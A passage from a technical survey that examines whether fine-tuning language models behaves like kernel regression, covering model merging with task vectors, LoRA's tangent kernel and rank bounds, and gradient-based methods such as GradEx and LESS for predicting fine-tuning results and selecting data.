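The more recent experiment by Porrello and colleagues uses T5-base and six tasks in which the model judges whether one text follows from another or answers a question. The single-task column is again estimated from the share of accuracy kept.

| Training method | Single task (estimated) | Merged, best scaling | Merged, full length |
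|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86% | 75.7% | 65.5% |
| Attention layers only | 86% | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| Linearized | 83% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| Linearized, with interference penalty | 80% | 78.7% | 78.6% |

The language results follow the image results, but linearized training adds only 1.2 points when the scaling factor is tuned, compared with more than 10 points at full length. Someone who can tune the scaling factor on validation data would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of linearization.

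The single-task estimates are more direct evidence on whether fine-tuning is linear. Forcing T5-base to stay linear lowers performance by about 3 points on average across six tasks, including SNLI, MNLI and QNLI, where kernel regression with RoBERTa fell clearly short of fine-tuning. This suggests that such tasks can have fairly good linear solutions. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and amounts of data, and T5's pretraining may have prepared it better for these tasks.

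The interference penalty in the last row builds on the linear formula. A task vector τ should change the outputs as little as possible on inputs from another task, so Porrello and colleagues penalize the average squared size of φ(x) · τ on those inputs. This average depends on the other task's data only through one matrix, which is computed in advance. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, so they approximate it layer by layer with products of two much smaller matrices. On the smallest CLIP model, the penalty raised merged accuracy from 78.8% to 86.0%. On T5-base, it raised the merged score by less than 2 points and lowered scores on the individual tasks by about 3.

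### Combining models without linearizing them

Jin and colleagues proposed training only the attention layers to get the benefits of linearity with less computation. They found that CLIP models trained this way lose less accuracy when linearized afterward, and concluded that attention layers show kernel behavior. On Flan-T5-base, the merged model's average rose to 85.3%, well above both other methods.

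Their own follow-up test suggests that the benefit for merging depends little on training only the attention weights. On the smallest CLIP model, merging gave 70.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.4% after training only the attention weights. Training the attention layers, the other large layers and all their biases gave 77.8%, which is nearly all of the same gain.

Later results also count against the idea that attention-only training is close to linear. When Porrello and colleagues added attention-only task vectors at full length, the smallest CLIP model scored 22.5%, even lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. With T5-base and tuned scaling, attention-only training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas with Flan-T5 it had done better. The two experiments used different models, tasks and training settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

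*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, adding a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change to be orthogonal to one another and to have length 1. The penalty also makes different tasks' vectors more nearly orthogonal. The proof that it reduces interference assumes the linear approximation, but the method doesn't require a linearized model.

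On the largest CLIP model, the penalty raised the merged accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning from 84.1% to 88.2%, above the 86.2% for linearized training. On the two smaller models, linearized training was still about 1.3 points more accurate. So fine-tuned models can merge well without being linear, at least when they are large enough.

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the merged large model keeps 100% of its single-task accuracy. This is partly because the penalty makes the single-task models less accurate. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept puts single-task accuracy at about 94% with ordinary fine-tuning and 88% with the penalty. For the smallest model, the same estimate falls from 91% to 78%.

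Linearized training has a clearer advantage when the aim is to remove an ability. Subtracting a task vector should make the model fail at that task while leaving its other abilities intact. Liu and colleagues subtracted as much as they could while keeping at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet. For the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the removed task fell from 64.5% to 18.1% with ordinary task vectors, 16.3% with orthogonal ones and 8.4% with linearized ones. In a similar test, Porrello and colleagues reduced it to 3.5% by combining linearized training with their interference penalty.

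## Low-rank and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so practitioners often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. LoRA is the most common method, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used it in their penalty experiments. A model's output is already a nonlinear function of its weight matrices, and LoRA adds a second source of nonlinearity because these matrices now contain a product of two trained matrices.

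### LoRA's tangent kernel

Take a layer that turns a vector z into h = W₀z, where W₀ has m rows and n columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and computes

h = W₀z + BAz,

where A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Usually A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

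Write d for the gradient of the model's output with respect to h. In full fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is d zᵀ, so for two inputs the layer contributes

(d · d′)(z · z′)

to the tangent kernel. With LoRA, the gradient with respect to B is d (Az)ᵀ, and the gradient with respect to A is Bᵀd zᵀ, which is zero while B is zero. The layer's contribution becomes

(d · d′)(Az · Az′).

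The only change is that A multiplies z and z′. Because A is random, this is a random projection from n dimensions to r. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection, suitably scaled, nearly preserves the inner products among a finite set of vectors if r is large enough. Malladi and colleagues conclude that LoRA with a large enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged.

The derivation treats B as zero throughout training. Once B is no longer zero, A also receives a gradient, so Az changes. To justify ignoring this change, Malladi and colleagues apply their theorem about natural tasks to LoRA, but to do so they let the rank grow in proportion to the network's width.

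This result also covers only plain gradient descent. With Adam, LoRA can change the kernel however high the rank is. Under sign descent, which approximates early training with Adam, the full kernel contains z · sign(z′), while LoRA's contains Az · sign(Az′). At high rank, LoRA's term becomes proportional to z · z′/‖z′‖. For z = (1, 0), the full kernel gives the same value for z′ = (3, 1) and z′ = (1, 3), but LoRA's value is three times as large for (3, 1) as for (1, 3).

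### How high the rank has to be

For N training examples, the probability that any kernel entry is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible entry is at most

4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

The sufficient rank therefore grows with log N and, for small errors, with 1/ε². With 32 examples, the bound requires a rank of about 5,000 to ensure that every error is below 10% with 95% probability. That is over six times the width of RoBERTa-base. Malladi and colleagues used rank 8 in their experiments, which is too low for the bound to give any guarantee, because its limit on the failure probability exceeds 1 for every ε.

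In practice, LoRA probably preserves the kernel better than this. For vectors of length 1, the standard deviation of Az · Az′ at rank 8 is between 0.35 and 0.5, a large error for one layer. But LoRA usually adapts many matrices, each with its own random A, so their errors partly cancel. If 24 matrices contributed equally, the error would fall to between 0.07 and 0.10.

Small errors in the kernel entries can still matter, because kernel regression multiplies by the inverse of the kernel matrix. In *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, Zheng and Proutiere (2026) derive the gap between the final predictions of full fine-tuning and LoRA when both stay linear. For squared loss, each method fits the part of the residual that its tangent features can produce on the training inputs, and the gap is the difference between these two parts. An adapter with fewer trained weights than training outputs generally can't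 fit all the outputs, so a gap can remain even when both methods stay linear. Zheng and Proutiere reduce the gap by choosing the starting values of A and B from the pretrained model's gradient and curvature.

### LoRA and its kernel on six tasks

Malladi and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, using prompts and plain gradient descent. The scores below are for 64 examples per label, and the QQP score is F1.

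| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full kernel | LoRA's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

LoRA comes within 1 point of full fine-tuning on every task. On the three sentiment tasks, each kernel also comes within about 1 point of the method it approximates. On the sentence-pair tasks, LoRA's kernel trails LoRA by 4.4 to 7.8 points, while the full kernel trails full fine-tuning by 2.4 to 5.5. LoRA may therefore be somewhat further from kernel regression than full fine-tuning, although the scores on these tasks vary by several points between draws of the data.

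As Malladi and colleagues point out, the fact that LoRA preserves the kernel can explain why it matches full fine-tuning only if full fine-tuning itself behaves like kernel regression. On QNLI, full fine-tuning consistently failed their tests for kernel behavior, yet LoRA still matched it, so kernel preservation can't be the reason there. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning also tests only the claim about accuracy.

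### Kernels from single rows and columns

Methods that don't use LoRA's random projection can also keep the kernel's shape. *RoCoFT* (Kowsher, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2024) trains only a few rows or columns of each weight matrix and freezes the rest. If only row i is trained, the layer contributes dᵢdᵢ′ (z · z′) to the kernel, which keeps the similarity of the layer's inputs but replaces d · d′ with a single term. Training only column j instead keeps d · d′ and replaces z · z′ with zⱼzⱼ′. The rows aren't random, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives no reason to expect a good approximation.

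Kowsher and colleagues computed these kernels for RoBERTa-base on the same few-shot tasks. They divided each kernel matrix by its norm to remove differences in overall scale, then measured its distance from the full kernel. The table shows some of their results with 16 examples per label, using sums of absolute values as the norm.

| Task | Distance, one row | Distance, LoRA | Score, full kernel | Score, one row | Score, LoRA's kernel |
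|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 4.6% | 8.4% | 58.2 | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| Subj | 6.1% | 6.9% | 88.6 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| MRPC | 7.3% | 15.5% | 73.4 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| SST-2 | 9.3% | 9.0% | 88.3 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | 17.7% | 13.9% | 53.0 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| SNLI | 19.8% | 12.0% | 57.8 | 56.0 | 55.7 |

Most distances for rows and columns are between 5% and 15%, with MNLI, SNLI and TREC somewhat higher. Because the method trains only about 83,000 of the model's 125 million weights, distances this small suggest that the pretrained gradients are highly redundant. LoRA's distances are in roughly the same range, close to the 7% to 10% estimated above for 24 matrices.

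The distances predict accuracy poorly, though. The one-row kernel is much closer to the full kernel on MRPC than on SNLI, but it loses 4.1 points on MRPC and only 1.8 on SNLI. With 64 examples per label, the loss on MRPC grows to 7 points. Like cosine similarity, this distance can hide small differences that affect classification.

Kowsher and colleagues argue that if the full kernel predicts full fine-tuning, and the small kernel is close to the full one, then training the few weights should work about as well as training all of them. In their results on the GLUE tasks, training three rows per matrix worked better, averaging 85.7 against 84.3 for LoRA and 83.6 for full fine-tuning. Nearly equal kernels would explain similar scores but not this difference, which may come from the learning rates or overfitting.

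### Training both factors of a linear model

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) assumes that the model stays linear in its weight matrices, but lets both A and B train. The loss is then convex in the total weight change BA, but not in A and B jointly. Training could therefore, in principle, get stuck in a spurious local minimum, where no small change to A and B lowers the loss even though a better solution exists.

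For N examples with K outputs each, they prove two results:

- Full fine-tuning has a best solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.
- If r(r + 1)/2 > KN, LoRA has no spurious local minima once a small random term is added to the loss.

With one output per example, the required rank is therefore about √(2N). Both proofs rely on counting dimensions. The training loss depends on the weight change only through the resulting changes in the KN outputs. A solution of rank r can vary in r(r + 1)/2 independent ways within the directions it already uses. If this number exceeds KN, at least one variation leaves every output the same, and following it far enough lowers the rank. This step can be repeated until r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

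For the second result, if training stops at a point where LoRA isn't using its full rank, a row of A and the matching column of B are effectively spare and could add any small rank-one change. If no such change lowers the loss, convexity implies that no other weight change does either. A stopping point that uses the full rank must satisfy r(r + 1)/2 conditions with only KN numbers to adjust, and the random term almost surely makes this impossible. Ordinary LoRA has no random term, so counterexamples are possible but should be rare.

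Jang and colleagues tested this on a linearized RoBERTa-base with 32 examples and two outputs, for which the required rank is 11. On six tasks, LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but lower ranks took longer. They suggest that a low rank creates flat regions or saddle points that slow training.

The condition is much easier to satisfy than the one from the projection argument. With a single output per example, rank 8 is enough for 35 examples, but 100,000 examples would need rank 447. A model that generates text has an output for every token in its vocabulary. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, even 32 single-token examples would need rank 1,789, which is more than the width of many models.

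Despite this result, LoRA is not equivalent to kernel regression, even for a model that is exactly linear in its weights. Because training updates A, LoRA's own kernel changes while the full model's kernel stays fixed. The two methods also reach different solutions when LoRA is trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of A and B. This effectively penalizes the sum of the weight change's singular values, which favors low rank, whereas kernel regression with a penalty penalizes the sum of their squares.

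Kim, Kim and Ryu concluded in 2025 that, outside the kernel regime, LoRA either converges to a low-rank global minimum or "fails loudly". *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) cites this among several results on how starting one LoRA factor at zero steers training toward regions that contain global minima. It also cites Mu and Klabjan's proof that LoRA's convergence rate over a finite number of steps doesn't depend on the rank, although LoRA may end up far from where full fine-tuning does.

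### When the product of two trained matrices matters

The smallest LoRA adapter has one number in each factor, giving f(x) = (1 + ba)x, with b starting at zero. At x = 1, the kernel starts at a₀², where a₀ is the starting value of a. If training in very small steps changes the output by Δ, the kernel ends at √(a₀⁴ + 4Δ²). For Δ = 0.1, it grows by 2% if a₀ = 1 and twentyfold if a₀ = 0.1. Full fine-tuning of the single weight in f(x) = wx is exactly linear in w, so its kernel would stay constant in both cases. The kernel account of LoRA therefore holds only when the required change is small compared with a₀², a condition that has no counterpart in full fine-tuning.

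Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025) analyze the matrix version in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*. Their main model is linear, with inputs that have no preferred direction, more examples than input dimensions, and a correct weight change of low rank r*. They prove that after the first step, B stays within the r* main output directions of full fine-tuning's first gradient. If A starts small enough and LoRA's rank is at least 2r*, A also turns toward that gradient's main input directions, in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the input dimension.

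Full fine-tuning of this model is exactly kernel regression, but LoRA works only because A changes during training. If A stayed at its random initial value, LoRA could use only r random directions in the n-dimensional input space. With r = 8 and n = 1,024, even perfect training of B would remove less than 1% of the squared error on average. The projection argument fails here because similarities between different high-dimensional inputs are small, and at rank 8 the projection's errors are much larger than these similarities.

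The proof that A aligns requires the initial entries of A to be very small. Even in the best case, they must shrink with dimension as n^(−1.25), compared with n^(−0.5) for standard initialization. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by setting A and B from the main directions of the first full gradient. For the linear model, this initialization alone nearly recovers the correct weight change. For a single layer with the ReLU activation, they prove that training from it converges quickly. Their practical method, LoRA-One, also rescales the gradients. On Llama 2-7B at rank 8, it scored 6.9 points higher than ordinary LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

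These results are stronger evidence against a fixed random kernel for LoRA than against linear fine-tuning in general. On two of the tasks Zhang and colleagues tried with T5-base, a single step along the first full gradient did better than a full LoRA training run, and that gradient depends only on the pretrained model and the training data. The pretrained model's gradients may therefore contain much of the information needed for fine-tuning, and random projection to a low rank may lose most of it.

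Nwemadji and colleagues study an even smaller adapter, of rank one, on a target that depends on a single direction ω* in the input. The pretrained model already contains this direction with strength μ between 0 and 1, and LoRA adds a trained direction ω with a trained coefficient u:

f(x) = σ((μω* + uω) · x).

Here σ is an activation function, u starts near zero and ω starts in a random direction, so its overlap m with ω* is close to zero. If σ is linear, then near the start

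du/dt = (1 − μ)m − u and dm/dt = (1 − μ)u.

Neither number can grow without the other, and both grow more slowly when the factor 1 − μ, the error left by pretraining, is smaller. These equations imply that the search for the right direction takes about 21 times as long at μ = 0.9 as at μ = 0.5. Full fine-tuning of the same linear model would reduce its error at the same relative rate for every μ. For some more complicated activation functions, the search time diverges at certain values of μ, though training on squared labels at first can prevent this.

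The kernel approximation fails here because LoRA's starting direction is almost orthogonal to the one it needs. In 1,000 dimensions, kernel regression with u at zero would remove only about 0.1% of the squared error, so nearly all learning comes from turning ω. A small remaining error makes full fine-tuning more kernel-like, but it prolongs the phase in which this adapter has to learn its feature, the reverse of what Malladi and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The delay does limited harm because the squared error at μ = 0.9 starts at only 4% of its value at μ = 0.5.

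In tests with small vision transformers, longer pretraining reduced accuracy after LoRA. One model was pretrained on handwritten letters and then adapted to pictures of clothing. Its checkpoint from epoch 5 reached 80.2% accuracy on the clothing task, and the one from epoch 100 reached 77.5%, although it was better at recognizing letters. This agrees with the theory, but the later checkpoint may have been harder to adapt for reasons unrelated to LoRA, such as features that had become too specific to letters.

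### Learning rate, rank and the starting point

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, show how the learning rate determines whether the product of the two factors matters. They analyze a single LoRA layer trained by sign descent on one example, as the width n and rank r grow. If A starts random and B starts at zero, the layer's output changes in each step by an amount of the order of the larger of

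ηr and η²rn,

where η is the learning rate. The ηr term comes from training B while A keeps its random start, which is all that LoRA's fixed kernel includes. The η²rn term requires both factors to move, and it is larger whenever η is well above 1/n. To keep updates from vanishing or exploding, Chen and colleagues find that η should be about 1/√(nr), far above 1/n when the rank is much smaller than the width. For a width of 2,048 and rank 16, the kernel's term would be only about 9% of the other.

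They nevertheless suggest that A acts like a fixed random projection at high rank, because the change in A during a step has little effect on that step. But these changes accumulate over many steps. By their own scaling, the entries of Az grow from order 1 to order √(n/r), or about 11 at these sizes, so A can't have stayed near its random initialization. A fixed projection seems more plausible when the rank approaches the width.

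Starting instead with B random and A at zero gives terms of order ηn and η²nr. The suitable learning rate is then about 1/n, the same as for full fine-tuning, and at the same width and rank the product term, η²nr, is less than 1% of the other term. This version of LoRA should therefore be nearly linear in the factor that learns. In experiments on language and image models, and in RLVR on Llama-3.1-8B, its best learning rate hardly changed with rank and usually matched that of full fine-tuning. However, this learning rate changes the layer's output by a fixed amount per step regardless of the model's width, so the layers above need not respond linearly.

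Chen and colleagues measured learning rates rather than kernels. In Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs, the kernel changed mainly in size, which could mean that LoRA's features barely changed direction. But a kernel that changes only in size can still make training nonlinear, as in the one-number adapter, where the kernel grows twentyfold. Measuring the error of first-order predictions for LoRA-tuned models can reveal this kind of nonlinearity.

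## Predicting fine-tuned models from gradients at the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning stays close to the linearization, we can compute its result before training starts, using only the pretrained model's outputs and gradients on the training and test examples. The condition number discussed earlier uses just two eigenvalues of the kernel. Other methods use the gradients themselves to estimate how a model would score after fine-tuning, without actually training it. Comparing these estimates with the results of real runs tests the kernel account more directly than the condition number does.

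### How GradEx estimates a training run

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, developed a method called GradEx to choose helpful training data. Someone fine-tuning a model for one task often has data from many other tasks, and some of it makes the model worse at that task. In the paper's experiments with TinyLlama-1.1B on 38 kinds of instruction, the model did better on 18 of them when trained on that task alone than when another task's data was added. Finding the best combination by trial and error would take about 275 billion training runs, one for each subset of the 38 tasks.

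GradEx replaces these runs with a single run and many small regressions:

1. Train the model once on all the tasks together. Call the resulting weights θ*.
2. At θ*, compute the model's output and its gradient for every training example. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to 100 numbers.
3. For each subset of tasks, fit a logistic regression with the shortened gradients as features. This takes less than two seconds on an ordinary processor.
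4. Turn the 100 fitted coefficients back into a weight change, add it to θ*, and evaluate the model at those weights on the target task.

For a label y of 1 or −1, the regression minimizes the average over the subset's examples of

log(1 + exp(−y [f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*)])).

The expression in square brackets is the model linearized around θ*, so the third step amounts to kernel regression with logistic loss instead of squared loss. The shortened gradients give an approximation of the kernel, by the same random-projection argument that Malladi and colleagues applied to LoRA. In a test on FLAN-T5-Base, the error stopped falling once the shortened gradients had more than 100 entries.

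Comparing gradients directly is simpler but works badly. The cosine similarity between two tasks' average gradients correlated below 0.2 with the loss after training on both. Gradient similarity describes only the first training step, while the regression also accounts for errors shrinking during training and for redundant examples.

GradEx expands around θ*, the weights of a model already trained on all the tasks, rather than around the pretrained weights. That training may have changed the tangent features. GradEx's estimates are compared with scores from fine-tuning the pretrained model on each subset. Accurate estimates would therefore show that models trained on different subsets behave much like a linear model around θ*, which is a weaker claim than kernel behavior from the pretrained weights onward.

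### Accuracy and savings

Li and colleagues tested GradEx with two methods of selecting tasks. The first adds tasks one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the loss most. The second scores each task by the average loss across many random subsets that contain it. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, GradEx needed 17.6 times less computation than real training with the first method and 43.3 times less with the second. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps, it needed 30.5 and 44.8 times less.

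They report that the estimated losses are within 1% of the true ones. This figure is the average of the squared error divided by the squared loss, so a typical error is its square root. The typical error is between 1.5% and 3% for most of the five models, but about 9% for GPT-2 on StrategyQA.

Even an error of 2% could be too large for ranking subsets. Each random subset contains 75% of the tasks, so any two share at least half of all the tasks and probably have similar losses. Guessing the same loss for every subset might then look accurate too. The results after selection are better evidence. With TinyLlama-1.1B, tasks chosen from the estimates gave toxicity and truthfulness scores within about 1% of those from tasks chosen by real training runs, so the estimates must rank the tasks reasonably well.

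In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later dropped the first training run and took the gradients at the pretrained weights, which makes their results more relevant to kernel behavior. They estimated the accuracy of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning on random groups of three language tasks. With gradients reduced to 400 numbers, the estimates were off by 4.3% to 4.8% and took 105 times less computation than fine-tuning the models.

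However, the correlation between estimated and true performance was at most 0.6. The forecasts are clearly better than chance, but a straight-line fit to them explains at most 36% of the variation in true performance between groups.

Li and colleagues used the estimates to decide which of ten datasets should share an adapter. With Llama-3-8B, the resulting adapters averaged 88.6% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for a single adapter trained on all ten. But grouping the datasets by the similarity of their gradients, without any regression, scored only 0.8 points lower. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on predicting the results of training.

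### The denominator of the first-order error

Both studies also test the linearization claim itself. They fine-tune a model, then compare its outputs with the first-order prediction at the same weights. Their measure is the squared error of that prediction divided by the squared output of the fine-tuned model:

[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) − ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)]² / f(x; θ)².

The 2024 study replaces θ₀ with θ*. Across twelve models, the error ranged from about 0.00003 to 0.007 when the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25% of their overall size. The next table shows the errors for LoRA from the 2025 study, which started from the pretrained weights. The last column gives their square roots, which are easier to interpret.

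| Model | Error at 0.05% movement | Error at 0.25% movement | Square root at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00091 | 0.0054 | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00067 | 0.0052 | 7.2% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.000045 | 0.00014 | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 2.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0025 | 0.023 | 15% |

These errors are small relative to the output, but kernel behavior depends on their size relative to the change in the output. Suppose fine-tuning changes a typical output of Llama-3.2-1B by 15% of its final size. An error of 7.3% would then mean that the linearization misses about half the change. If fine-tuning changes the output completely, the same error would be minor. Neither set of error tables includes how far the outputs moved, so we can't tell which case applies.

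The two-weight model abx shows that this measure can be small even when the kernel changes a lot. When its target was 3, the linearized model gave 3 and the real one gave 3.22, while the kernel grew by 66%. The squared error divided by the squared output is 0.47%, which would count as an error below 1%. Adding a constant of 20 to the model's output would lower the figure to 0.009% without changing the training or the growth of the kernel.

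We should take a small error as evidence of linear training only if the linearization does much better than predicting that fine-tuning changes nothing. If the outputs move by 5%, that baseline has an error of only 0.25% by this measure. Malladi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for RoBERTa by measuring how much of the improvement in accuracy the linearized model recovered.

The errors also grow more slowly with distance than curvature would suggest. If the second-order term dominated and the output stayed about the same size, moving five times as far in the same direction would make the error 25 times as large and its square 625 times as large. The squared errors in the table grow by factors of 3 to 17. This could be partly because the weight changes at different distances point in different directions, or because some of the measured error comes from something other than curvature,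 such as numerical precision.

Adapter tuning, which inserts small trainable layers into the network, gives even stranger results. At 0.25% movement, the squared errors are 0.07 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.075 for Llama-3.2-3B, which means typical errors of about 27%. For the 8-billion and 13-billion models, they are about 0.000003 and 0.0000015. Model size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than four orders of magnitude. The adapters may have hardly changed the larger models' outputs, in which case almost any approximation would have a tiny error.

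All five LoRA errors for the 8-billion-parameter model, and their standard deviations, are identical to those for Llama-3-8B in the 2024 study, which expanded around the weights after training on all tasks. It is therefore unclear which starting point the errors belong to, and the two sets of results should not count as separate confirmations.

### Errors that come from changing the prompt

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) seems to extend the evidence to larger models. It reports errors on SST-2 of 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0076 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, 0.00077 for Llama-2-13B and 0.00074 for CodeLlama-34B, and presents them as errors of a first-order expansion in the model's weights.

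But the paper uses SST-2 to study in-context learning, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. For these experiments, the paper's appendix describes a first-order expansion in the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The expansion predicts how changing the examples changes the output.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It measures how well such an expansion predicts outputs on SST-2 when the embeddings change by 15% to 40%. One of its results for DeepSeek-7B is 0.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.04%, and the 2026 paper gives the same figures as its error for in-context learning. The SST-2 errors are therefore probably evidence that large models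 respond smoothly to changes in their prompts, not evidence about fine-tuning. They also have the same denominator problem, because they appear to be squared errors relative to the output.

The kernel in the 2026 paper's title compares subsets of tasks, so it is not the tangent kernel either. Two subsets count as similar if they differ in only a few tasks. The method estimates results for many subsets with GradEx, then fits a kernel regression that predicts the result for any other subset. The regression can therefore represent cases where two tasks help only in combination.

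For smaller models, the paper does expand in the weights themselves. The first-order expansion had a relative error of 2.4% for a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic. On the same kind of task, the rank correlation between predicted and true results was only 0.30 for addition and 0.52 for a quadratic formula. Some of this shortfall may come from the second regression, but a first-order error of a few percent doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

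Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain why. Suppose the first-order error averages at most δ within a region of radius D, the gradients have size at most G, and the random projection distorts inner products by at most a fraction ε. Then the training loss at the estimated weights is within

2δ + 4GDε

of the lowest loss in the region. Here δ is an absolute error, not a percentage of the output. To rank two subsets reliably, this bound would have to be smaller than the difference between their losses, and even then it would apply only to training loss.

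### Choosing instruction data by gradient similarity

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use gradients to select instruction data for a particular ability, given only a few examples of it. Their method relies on a first-order approximation of a single training step. If the model takes a plain gradient step on example z, the loss on another example z′ changes by about

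−η ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z; θₜ).

For a model with one output, the inner product equals the product of the two examples' output derivatives and the tangent kernel at the current weights. An example is therefore useful if it is similar to the target examples and the model still gets it wrong.

LESS first fine-tunes the model with LoRA for four passes over a random 5% of the data and saves the weights after each pass. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient of every target example and the update that Adam would make for every candidate example, and reduces each to 8,192 numbers. It then adds up their cosine similarities across the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, and trains a fresh model on the 5% of the data with the highest totals. Cosine similarity works better than the inner product because long answers tend to have smaller average gradients, so the inner product would favor short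 ones.

Fine-tuning on data that LESS selected from about 270,000 examples raised Llama-2-7B's average score on three benchmarks to 49.3, compared with 46.0 for a random 5% of the examples. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, question answering in several languages, and reasoning.

If the tangent kernel stayed fixed, the pretrained model's gradients should have worked about as well as gradients taken after the initial training. But choosing data with the pretrained model's gradients gave an average score of 46.2, practically the same as choosing it at random. Gradients from one checkpoint after the initial training gave an average of 47.8.

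This comparison is not quite fair. The pretrained model has no running averages for Adam, so Xia and colleagues had to use the formula for plain gradient descent with it. In another experiment, where the initial training used all the data, the plain formula scored 49.7 and the Adam formula 50.5. The choice of formula could therefore account for about half of the 1.6-point gap between the pretrained model and a single checkpoint. It can't easily account for the further 1.5 points gained from using four checkpoints. If the gradients kept the same directions throughout training, adding more checkpoints would hardly change the ranking.

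Although the gradients seem to change during training, data chosen with one model's gradients can be just as useful for another model. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients gave Mistral-7B an average of 59.4 on the three benchmarks, the same as data chosen with Mistral's own gradients and 2.3 points above random data. This suggests that the similarities between examples depend partly on the data, not just on the model. But in a single run on the multilingual questions, data chosen with gradients from the much weaker Pythia-1B gave Llama-2-7B 51.7, slightly below the 52.7 for random data.

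### Whether instruction tuning shows kernel behavior

In an appendix to *LESS*, Xia and colleagues infer from the results with different checkpoints that the gradient features change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. Using more data for the initial training helped only a little, raising the average from 49.3 with 5% of the data to 50.5 with all of it. They take this as a sign that the features change much less later.

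This isn't necessarily evidence against kernel behavior, because LESS uses gradients of the loss, whereas kernel behavior concerns gradients of the output. The loss gradient also depends on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, which change as the model learns. The loss gradient can therefore change direction even if every tangent feature stays fixed.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the tangent features are (1, 0) for the first token's score and (0, 1) for the second's. At the start, the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the errors are 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss gradient points along (0.9, 0.1). After the model has learned the first token, both errors are 0.1 and the gradient points along (1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two gradients is only 0.78, although the tangent features have not changed.

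Something similar can happen with squared loss, but with a fixed kernel those errors shrink in a simple way that we can calculate in advance. Under cross-entropy, the error for each token depends nonlinearly on the scores of every token in the vocabulary. Most kernel theory assumes squared loss, so it gives little guidance on how much the loss gradients should change under cross-entropy. Xia and colleagues point out that gradient features can change substantially under cross-entropy even in a model with kernel behavior. Their results are evidence against using the pretrained model's loss gradients to select data, but they don't show whether the tangent kernel changed.

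Malladi and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question either. An instruction works somewhat like a prompt, which would make small corrections more likely. But the answer to an instruction can be hundreds of tokens long, while the classification tasks had one-word answers, and a base model is unlikely to be nearly right about every token of a good answer.

The direct test would be to compute the kernel before and after training, which Xia and colleagues considered infeasible. Llama-2 has about 32,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Every position in an answer also counts as a separate input, because the model predicts each token from a different context. If the answers in their 270,000 examples averaged 100 tokens, there would be 27 million inputs. The kernel would then have about 7 × 10¹⁴ entries for each of the 32,000 outputs, even without the entries that relate different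 outputs.

But a test for kernel behavior doesn't need all of these entries. A sample of examples and tokens would show whether the kernel changes, though it might miss changes that affect only rare tokens. Wang and colleagues tracked a kernel during LoRA training of two 8-billion-parameter models, as described earlier, so this is possible at that size, at least for a sentiment task.

### Attributing predictions to training examples

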